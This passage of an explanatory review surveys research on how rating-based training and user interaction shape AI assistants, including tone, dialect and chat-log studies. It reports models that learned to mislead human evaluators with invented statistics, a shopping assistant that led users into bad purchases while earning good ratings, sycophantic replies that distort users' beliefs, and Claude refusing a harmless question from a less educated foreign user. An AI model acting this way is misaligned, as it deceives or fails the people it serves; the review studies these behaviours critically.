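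Han and colleagues also used the heart predictor, without training on it, to score answers from ten earlier versions of the assistant. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts the versions had produced among users. They suggest using the predictor, alongside other checks, to stop releases that would lower the number of hearts. That would be the kind of selection among releases discussed in the previous section.

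To find out whether users' tastes had changed, Meta could have moved all three groups to the same assistant afterwards and compared how they rated it. If people from the aggressive group had then found ordinary answers cold, that would have suggested that the cheerful assistant had changed their standards.

A developer might also use signals other than hearts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on what people write after an unsatisfactory answer. In the WildChat logs, they found that 26.5% of user messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, while 1.25% expressed praise. One of their methods has the model rewrite the poor answer using the user's complaint, then trains it to prefer the rewrite.

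Training on preferences inferred from conversations could teach a very different style from training on Meta's hearts, which rewarded cheerfulness. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, and found that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. The two products attract different people and tasks, but the type of signal also matters, since people rarely send a heart to thank an assistant for a well-organised table. Jin and colleagues also summarise each user's history as a "persona" and train the model to suit it. This helps users whose preferences are lost in average ratings, such as the people who wanted the brisk reply in the introduction. It also gives the model the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify susceptible users.

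### Human evaluators and wrong answers

An older experiment with real people tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the passages, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it.

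Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. For the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general user preferences. For programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

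Researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary feedback training teaches models to mislead. A later reanalysis of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on whether the training was ordinary. (Carroll is also an author of the experiment with simulated users.) The program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model was never given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

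Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer climbed while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but the newer model or the written reasoning must also have helped remove that pattern.

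Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information, since human evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That is a fair description of much rating work, but their paper had not mentioned the cuts. The reanalysis covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun that experiment with the fault corrected.

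The finding that holds up is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. People did accept more wrong answers after this training, but the reward model for the reading questions could not check the facts, so the result is weak evidence about training in which it can. The study also measured only single judgements made within minutes, and did not test whether evaluators became more gullible afterwards.

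### Rating an answer after the outcome

Many of these failures depend on people rating an answer before they know the outcome. The user with the imaginary booking, for example, is pleased until the day of the flight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called hindsight feedback, in which raters see the consequences of the advice before they score it. Their method simulates these consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and can expose people to harm.

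The main example is a shopping assistant. A simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution but can't see the specifications, so they have to ask the assistant. After it answers, the customer buys something or nothing, and a larger language model works out whether the purchase meets the need. The customer rates the service only after that. The predicted outcome must not depend on what the assistant said. The assistant can make a customer believe that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't change the specification used in the simulation, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes.

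The researchers gave each decision a true value: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an item without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. Paying $1,000 when a suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8. When the assistant learned from immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the decisions fell below zero; when it learned from hindsight ratings, both rose.

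Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to one of the two kinds of assistant. The participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and chose whether to keep it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
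|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two assistants similar ratings right after the chat, although one was leading people into bad purchases. A developer comparing the assistants by thumbs-up ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

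The experiment is good evidence that hindsight helps when an assistant can mislead people about facts. In the shopping task, the researchers told participants what they needed, and no conversation could change that standard. Hindsight is harder to rely on when an assistant can change people's preferences. It resembles the "final reward" in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, which favours converting Bob. Someone whose taste has changed may be sincerely pleased with the outcome, so hindsight ratings would reward the assistant for changing it.

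When users give their ratings also matters. In the action-advice setting, the simulated users enjoyed the risky step, so ratings given that evening would still favour bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

### The proposal to train for well-being

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. This mode would be for relationships, habits and hard decisions, while approval in the moment could remain the target for tasks such as coding and summarising. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks along, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would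 briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

One of their examples is a person who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the situation. Ratings of individual replies won't capture that harm.

The proposal includes three kinds of training signal, which require very different amounts of work. The easiest method is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's perspective or tolerate uncertainty. Developers would still have to check that these features predict better lives when they come from an assistant. A harder method is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The hardest is to compare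 whole conversations by their results, such as less regret or greater clarity, which requires contacting people again days or weeks later. Existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, could supply some of the measurements.

Anderson and colleagues respond to several objections to such an assistant. It might be preachy and unpopular, so they want it to be optional. Following people over time threatens their privacy, so they ask for consent and minimal data collection. They concede that well-being is a contested idea and that an optional mode can still steer people through its defaults and labels, and they want outsiders to audit those choices. They also argue that a better interface could not replace new training, because it would keep working against a model trained to please.

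The August 2026 paper argues for a research programme and doesn't report training or testing a model. It only partly addresses a difficulty raised by the theory in the previous section. An assistant trained on how satisfied people are a month later could change what satisfies them during that month. It could score well by helping someone repair a friendship, or by lowering what they expect of friends, and questionnaires about life satisfaction may not distinguish the two. Developers would also need measures that don't depend on the user's changed standards, such as whether the person still sees the friend, and a way to judge which changes the person would have endorsed beforehand.

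The follow-ups would be valuable even if developers didn't train models on them. Developers could randomly assign people to different assistants and question them before, during and after weeks of use to see whether they changed, and whether the change lasted after they stopped using the assistant.

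## Prompt tests: which ways of asking get better answers

An assistant can teach its users a way of asking only if they gain something by asking that way. Researchers test whether they do by asking a model the same question in different ways and comparing the answers. One version of a biology question might open with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and another with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" If the model reliably answers one version better, the opening words must be the cause.

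Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. The questions often come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. This format makes accuracy easy to measure, but the tests leave out much of what people want from an assistant, such as a tactful email or advice that fits their situation.

### Politeness

For *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues wrote eight versions of a prompt in English, Chinese and Japanese, from very polite to insulting, and had native speakers rank them. On 5,700 English questions, GPT-3.5 got 60% right with the politest prompt and 52% with the rudest. Llama-2-70B, a chat model from Meta, fell from 55% to 28%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored about 76% with both the politest and the rudest prompts, and its best and worst results (79% and 74%) came from neighbouring levels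 in the middle of the scale. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with the second-rudest prompt. In Chinese, the politest prompt gave some of its worst results, perhaps because Chinese exam questions contain no courtesies.

In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* (2024), Johns Hopkins University researcher Nathan Bos offered two reasons why courtesy might help. Polite wording may steer a model towards the more courteous, and probably more credible, parts of its training text, and "please" makes clear that a request follows.

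Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, got the opposite result with GPT-4o. They had ChatGPT write 50 questions in mathematics, science and history and an answer key, then asked GPT-4o each question in five tones. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

With 50 questions, a gap of four percentage points is two questions. Rudeness could produce that gap by, for example, turning three wrong answers right and one right answer wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen five times in eight. Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times and found the gap statistically significant, but repeating the same 50 questions can only show that the gap is steady for those questions, not that it would hold for other questions.

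The two researchers have since tested GPT-4o three more times. In a second *Mind Your Tone* paper, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions and added 570 from MMLU. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) used 570 MMLU questions with newly worded prompts and told the models to reason step by step.

| Test of GPT-4o | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Very rude minus very polite |
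|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% | +4.0 points |
| The same 50 questions, February 2026 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% | +0.4 |
| 570 MMLU questions, letter only | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | +0.2 |
| 570 MMLU questions, with reasoning | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.2% | −0.3 |

The advantage of rudeness had almost disappeared, and neutral prompts had moved from the middle to last place on the same 50 questions.

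In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried the prefixes from the first Penn State test on about 1,450 questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five, usually by a point or two. Of all 54 comparisons between tones, four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Ruder prompts did worse in three of the four, in philosophy and law, and very polite prompts did worse than neutral ones in the other. When the researchers pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, every gap was under two points. They calculated their margins of error across questions rather than across runs, which makes the margins a better guide to what would happen with new questions.

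In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested requests for explanations rather than multiple-choice questions. Their prompt set, PLUM, has 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, written in five tones, including friendly, deferential and blunt. Five models answered the prompts with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation and after a rude one. In English, the tone of the request made no statistically reliable difference, but answers scored 0.03 higher on a 0-to-1 scale after a polite conversation than after a rude one. In Hindi, neither the tone nor the earlier conversation mattered. In Spanish, answers to challenging requests, along the lines of "Seriously? You don't already know?", scored 0.07 higher than answers to friendly ones.

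The PLUM score averages eight automatic measures, including coherence, grammar and readability. It doesn't cover factual accuracy, and the readability formula was designed for English. The Spanish result may mean that blunt prompts produce better explanations, or only that they produce shorter sentences.

Tone affects the length of answers more clearly than their accuracy. In Kumar and Dobariya's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 44% less after the neutral prompt than after the polite one, while accuracy varied by at most three points in any of the four models. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, November 2026) quotes Kumar's summary that rude, urgent language elicits shorter responses and polite language longer ones. GPT-4o's answers roughly fit that pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's were longest, on average, after threatening prompts.

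### Why the results conflict

Small question sets explain part of the disagreement, and what the prompts ask for besides being polite or rude explains another part. Kumar and Dobariya kept their prefixes to a similar length, but the rude one begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", while the polite one asks the model to evaluate the question carefully. Any model that follows instructions should write less after the rude prompt. The prompts therefore differ in how much care they ask for as much as in how polite they are. The researchers examined 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got right after the neutral prompt but wrong after the rude one. In about 20, the model had chosen a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning.

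Yin and colleagues' rudest English prompt also used a stronger insult, calling the model a scumbag rather than a "poor creature". Their scoring counted refusals as wrong answers. In a separate test of stereotypes, Llama-2-70B often refused at that level of rudeness, so refusals may account for some of its drop to 28%. Its scores on the other prompts were between 49% and 55%.

Models also react differently to tone, and the same model's reaction can change between tests. In Dobariya and Kumar's 2026 test, threats cut GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82% to 71%, flattery cut Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 71% to 61%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher with threats than with any other tone. The researchers suggested that GPT-5-nano treated threats as attempted misuse and put its effort into safety checks. Two months later, with a differently worded threat and an instruction to reason, GPT-5-nano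 scored 86.9%, compared with 86.4% for the neutral prompt. Either change could have removed the drop, and nobody has tested them separately.

Some of these gaps may have nothing to do with tone. Kumar and Dobariya cite earlier work in which trivial changes in wording and format shifted accuracy by up to 76 points on some tests. A convincing experiment would need many wordings for each tone, plus several neutral rewordings of the same request. Tone would matter only if the gap between polite and rude prompts were larger than the gaps among the neutral ones.

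### Fluency, dialect and apparent education

Anyone can add or drop a "please". Fluency and dialect are much harder to change, and some of the gaps there are larger.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency and gave the 190,911 variants to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The quality of the responses differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, though not their misspellings. This is the reverse of the accommodation that might change users, since the assistant shifts its language towards the person's. It may suit someone who wants a simple explanation, but it defeats the purpose for someone who writes limited English and wants a polished job application.

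Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked models the same questions with and without a short biography of the user in front. The users included a neuroscientist in Boston, Jimmy in a small Texas town, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, a Russian villager with broken English. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B all did worse for the less educated users than they did with no biography.

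Those biographies vary the user's language along with their schooling. A further test matched language and hobbies so that only education and country differed. Claude Opus answered 95% of science questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69% for a less educated one. It scored 94% and 92% for the two Americans, and GPT-4 scored 95–96% for all four users. Llama 3's results are harder to interpret, because adding any biography may have lowered this small model's accuracy. It scored 89% with no biography, 67% for the educated American and 74% for the less educated one.

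Claude scored lower for reasons other than missing knowledge. Across the experiments, it refused 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. It declined to tell Alexei which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, though it answered the same question without a biography. Some replies mocked the user's way of speaking.

The models date from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way, although an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information. The experiment also mainly tests the effect of who the user appears to be, rather than how they ask. A user's dialect may suggest their schooling even if they don't mention it.

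### Where a gap comes from

When one style of prompt gets better answers than another, the gap may already have been present after the first stage of training, on ordinary text. It may also arise because one prompt is clearer. Or ratings may have taught the model to respond better to some styles, and only in that case is the gap an effect of feedback training.

Training text is a likely explanation for why models answer better in some languages than in others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models perform best in English because most of their training data comes from Western sources. The report describes a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A shortage of training text on a topic can explain such gaps without any preference among raters.

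Researchers can find what later training adds by comparing a chat model with its base model, which has had only the first stage of training. Yin and colleagues did this with Llama-2-70B. The base model's score fell by 3.5 points from the politest prompt to the rudest, while the chat model's fell by 26.7, so most of the drop arose after the first stage. But later training included sample answers as well as ratings, and it may have taught the model to refuse when insulted. The researchers also had to adapt the prompts to get usable answers from the base model. Developers could isolate the effect of the ratings by testing a model just before and just after feedback training. None of the later politeness studies described here compared even a base model with its chat version, though Kumar and Dobariya repeat the explanation that RLHF makes models sensitive to tone.

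Reward models offer a more direct test, because they learn from the comparisons. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into AAL. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" On average, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAL, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For the PIN question, one model scored a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but scored an answer disclosing the number higher when the text was in AAL.

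All 17 models also gave the AAL version of an answer a lower score, on average, than the mainstream version. The results were mixed for texts that people had written, mostly tweets. Six models favoured mainstream English and nine favoured AAL, several of them only slightly. The translation program may partly explain the lower scores for AAL answers, since AAL-speaking students had rated the naturalness of such translations at 3 out of 5, and a reward model might give unnatural text a lower score in any dialect. On the other hand, reward models don't normally score anything like tweets without a prompt.

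A reward model scores answers, and only the gaps between those scores affect training. Marking down every answer to a prompt in African American Language (AAL) equally would therefore not change how the assistant answers people who write in AAL. Lower scores for answers in AAL, however, teach the assistant to reply in mainstream English, which all 17 reward models preferred even when the prompt was in AAL. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

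If reward models were worse at recognising good answers to AAL speakers' prompts, training would improve those answers less. The 4-point drop suggests this could happen. But Mire and colleagues translated both prompts and answers, whereas an assistant's candidate answers would usually be in mainstream English. Translating only the prompts would show whether the user's dialect alone makes the reward model less accurate.

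A biased reward model does not prove that the raters were biased. It starts out as a language model and keeps what it learned from ordinary text, and Mire and colleagues found that AAL was scarce in the comparison data. At least three of their 17 models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits an assistant to comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO model's score for a text depends on how much that training raised or lowered the text's probability, so preferences from earlier stages largely cancel out. All three models scored mainstream English higher than the machine translations, but scored AAL higher in the texts that people had written. The comparisons therefore do not seem to have given these models a general bias against AAL.

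Researchers could separate the effect of rudeness from that of requested length by asking for both short and full answers, each politely and rudely. If the polite and rude requests for a short answer got the same results, the wish for brevity would explain the earlier gaps, rather than the insults. Zhou and colleagues partly separated the causes in their own study by distinguishing surface errors from vocabulary and organisation. Their models seem to have imitated weaker writing more than they misinterpreted it. A program trained to continue text might imitate its users without any ratings, although raters who like replies in their own register could encourage it.

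To explain the education gap, Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them.

### What a user could learn from the differences

Users are unlikely to learn to be polite or rude from differences in accuracy. If a model answers 88% of polite questions correctly and 86% of rude ones, a user would need to ask about 4,400 of each, and check every answer, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 20 questions a day, this would take more than a year, and the developer might well replace the model before then. The next model might do better with the other tone, or equally well with both, so the lesson would be of little use with other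 models.

People can learn which wording works when they can see the difference it makes. One try is enough to discover that "no extra text" gets a shorter answer, and a user who likes short answers may become curt as a result, even if "briefly, please" would have worked as well. A company that pays for each word a model generates can see the effect in its bill. Instead of retraining its staff, it could use software to standardise the wording of prompts before they reach the model, as Kumar and Dobariya suggest.

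Fluency has a bigger effect, but it is hard for users to learn from. To notice that better writing gets a better letter, a user has to write the better prompt and compare the results, which is hard for someone with limited English. Speakers of AAL who also know mainstream English can switch to it, and Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which some described the extra work of doing so in advance to get better results from language technology.

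Users can also adopt a tone without having found that it works. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline repeated the 2025 finding that rudeness helps, six months after Dobariya and Kumar had published their rerun. The finding was about GPT-4o, which most users could no longer choose. A reader who took the advice and became curt with ChatGPT would look the same in its chat records as one who had learned from experience that rudeness worked.

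## Chat records: how users adjust and what they approve

Chat records, which sometimes cover millions of conversations, show what people typed and which answers they rated, but seldom why. An average can also change even if no individual user does, because some people leave and others arrive.

### Learning to talk to a voice assistant

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple ran into this problem with records from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Their paper, *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), covers Americans who used a voice assistant on their phones for tasks such as checking the weather. They used "feedback effect" to mean any change in behaviour that comes from users' accumulated experience with the system.

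Each request received a perplexity score, which is low when the wording is typical and high when it is unusual. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while a question about the barometric pressure in a named place scores 27.1. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to a high-perplexity request as to a low-perplexity one.

The researchers followed 5,000 users for six months. They counted users as new if they had made no requests in the first 60 days. In their first month, new users' requests had 30% higher perplexity than those of existing users. The gap then gradually closed. The paper's abstract describes this as users learning to adjust the scope and wording of their requests.

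But the unusual requests may also have disappeared because the people making them gave up. Requests from new users who soon stopped using the assistant had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. If half of the new users belonged to each group, the overall average would start at 9.05 and fall to 7.5 once the first group had left, even if nobody changed how they wrote. Xiu and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, but we can't tell from the group averages how much each contributed. That would require comparing the early and late requests of the people who stayed.

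A second analysis supports the idea that bad answers drive people away, at least briefly. Reviewers judged whether the assistant had been helpful in one interaction from each of about 14,000 users. The researchers compared people with similar devices, requests and past use. After an unhelpful response, users were up to 3.2 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again. The gap was largest after about a day and no longer significant after about a week. The unhelpful responses weren't assigned at random, so this result depends on the comparison accounting for every relevant difference between users.

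Such departures distort feedback. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and all of them return, while 12 of the 40 dissatisfied users do not. A survey of the remaining 88 would find 68% satisfied instead of 60%. Xiu and colleagues calculate the same error for this 30-point gap in return rates, but the gap they measured after a single bad response was far smaller.

A developer training on user feedback would therefore learn mostly from people the assistant already suits, and the next version might suit them even better. This would look like the loop described in the introduction, in which changed users supply the next ratings, but it could happen without any user changing.

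The adjustment can also be explained without feedback training. The voice assistant understood a limited range of requests, so people had to find wordings that worked or give up. Today's assistants understand far more, so users probably have less to learn.

### Blunter from the first message

Some differences in how people write to machines appear before the machine has replied. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that people sent to human agents with messages to chatbots at Amazon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. There was no significant difference in how informative, clear or emotional the messages were.

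The messages came from the stage at which the company works out what the person wants, usually the opening message, so the chatbot had had little chance to influence anyone's style. Zhang and Yu suggest that people think of chatbots as less socially sensitive. People may have formed that view through years of using voice assistants, or they may see no reason to be polite to a machine. The two sets of messages also came from different conversations, and people may have taken different kinds of problems to human agents than to the chatbot.

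If people's typed requests become blunter over the years, it may just be because more of those requests go to machines, and not because assistants have taught people to be blunt.

### Who adapts to whom during a conversation

A user might still pick up the assistant's style as the conversation goes on. To test this, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used conversations in eight languages from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT logs. For two speakers A and B, she defines B's convergence towards A on some feature of language as

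chance that B's reply has the feature when A's message had it − chance that B's reply has the feature at all

Suppose a user includes a word such as "not" or "never" in 20% of all messages, but in 28% of replies to ChatGPT messages that contain one. The user's score for negation is 0.08. A score of zero means the user's wording is unrelated to ChatGPT's, and a negative score means the user is less likely than usual to use such words after ChatGPT does.

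Blevins measured nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which people choose largely without thinking. She also measured 100 common nouns, most of which have synonyms. For comparison, she calculated the same scores for two collections of conversations between people, DailyDialog (everyday conversations) and Ubuntu (technical-support chats). The table gives the English results.

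| Speaker | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, replying to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, replying to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

By this measure, users accommodate ChatGPT about as much as people accommodate each other, while ChatGPT accommodates its users much more. ChatGPT's average scores were higher than its users' in all eight languages. Users' scores showed no consistent trend over a conversation. They rose significantly in Russian, for example, and fell in Portuguese.

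ChatGPT's mirroring probably doesn't come from feedback training. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models continue conversations between people. Models with only the first stage of training generally mirrored the other speaker more than versions trained further, though those versions repeated more names.

The finding that users treat ChatGPT like another person is less secure than the similar scores suggest. Blevins's formula is equivalent to

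share of A's messages without the feature × (B's rate after messages with it − B's rate after messages without it)

Someone who writes "not" in 30% of replies to messages that contain it and in 20% of other replies scores 0.05 if half the messages they answer contain "not". The same behaviour scores only 0.01 if nine in ten do. Long messages contain most kinds of function word, and messages in the English WildChat sample were, on average, ten to fifteen times as long as those in the human conversations. Users could therefore respond more strongly to ChatGPT than people do to each other and still get a similar score.

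It's also hard to tell whether users are following ChatGPT or ChatGPT is following them. If a user likes to say "film" and ChatGPT copies it, the user's next "film" will count as convergence towards ChatGPT. Blevins suspects something similar happened with negation, where users scored 0.081 and the people in both human collections scored close to zero. ChatGPT scored 0.213.

In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) tried to separate the two directions in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, also from WildChat. They compared the function words in each user message with those in GPT-4o's previous message and with those in a random GPT-4o message from another conversation. If the user's messages become more like GPT-4o's previous messages than like the random ones as the conversation goes on, that suggests the user is adapting. The researchers then repeated the comparison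 for GPT-4o's messages.

GPT-4o adapted strongly to users at the start and then levelled off. Users gradually became more like it, but only in their use of personal pronouns. In 500 recorded phone calls between people, taken from the Switchboard collection, the speakers tended to become slightly less alike.

The users' drift is small, and its strength depends on which random messages serve as the comparison. The overall trend was clearly significant with one set (p = 0.003) but fell just short of significance with another (p = 0.056). Chen and colleagues repeated the draw with ten random seeds, and the results supported a positive trend. But a comparison message could come from any point in the other conversation, so the comparison doesn't control for how far along the conversation is. Late in a conversation, users may make more corrections and GPT-4o more apologies, which would put "I" and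 "you" into both sides' messages. The two could then look more alike without either adapting to the other.

The two studies are compatible because, as Blevins points out, someone who adjusts by the same small amount at every turn can end up sounding more and more like the other speaker. Other records show little sign of a strong influence on users. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract covering 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that users and the AI converged in meaning in about 77% of cases but diverged in language in about 57%, and that the AI led the accommodation.

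Randomly varying an assistant's style can show whether the assistant influences how its users write, rather than the reverse. In one such experiment, *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people had up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with a chatbot's help. About half got a friendly version, which encouraged them and added remarks about the surroundings. The rest got a direct version that kept to the route. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in message length, overall style or use of positive words.

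The chatbot's and the participants' writing did correlate, including in the use of personal pronouns and numbers. These correlations are weaker evidence, because the chatbot was also responding to the participants and both were discussing the same route.

Users were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot, averaging about 102 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 96 for the direct one. They also found the embassy more often (76% compared with 62%), although another 158 people who just followed written instructions did best. People can evidently like a style without adopting it. But the task took only a few minutes, so it can't tell us what months of daily use would do, or whether people carry an assistant's vocabulary into their speech and writing elsewhere.

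### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

Users' preferences matter for training even if users never imitate the responses they like. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

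Anthropic's summary of the research illustrates all three distortions with a person having relationship trouble. If Claude confirms without question that the partner is manipulative, the person may come to believe something false (reality distortion). If Claude tells them to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace a value they hold (value judgement distortion). And if Claude writes a confrontational message that they send unchanged, they may have done something they otherwise wouldn't (action distortion).

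| Type of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of risky conversations, and the number of people harmed is unknown. Sharma and colleagues compare the risk to a doctor's power over a patient, which does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. The researchers usually couldn't see what a user valued or what happened after the conversation.

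One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the second model's grades fell within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard when severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly graded one in twenty moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe total.

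The differences between topics are too large for such errors to explain easily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

Users mostly asked for the answers they got, such as whether they were in the wrong, what to do, or what to write to someone, and they seldom objected to them. In cases of reality distortion, false beliefs came most often from sycophancy, with Claude agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, and less often from Claude making something up. An assistant can also take over someone's decisions without flattering them, by writing every message they ask for.

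### What users approve and what some regret

Claude's users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the whole conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated interactions overall. The pattern was similar across subjects, so complaints about faulty code don't fully explain it.

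This doesn't establish that users prefer answers that could mislead them. Someone who asks whether an ex-partner treated them badly, and is told yes, may give a thumbs-up because the reply was sympathetic or quick. Experiments on flattery can test how the same person rates a franker answer, but the researchers had no such ratings. Users also rated whole conversations, so the researchers couldn't tell which reply had led to the thumbs-up. Few conversations get a rating, and Anthropic says that people tend to rate those that stand out as very helpful or very bad, and that the raters may not be typical users.

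Some users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. For example, some had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them. Conversations with signs of such distorted actions had fewer thumbs-up than average. But users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more thumbs-up than average.

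Ratings for distorted actions were low partly because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, which made it more likely to pick out unhappy users. People who regretted a message but never told Claude weren't counted. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably too low.

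In the shopping experiment, ratings given after the outcome exposed the misleading assistant. Such ratings could also identify messages that users regret sending, but they would be less useful for detecting false beliefs that users still hold.

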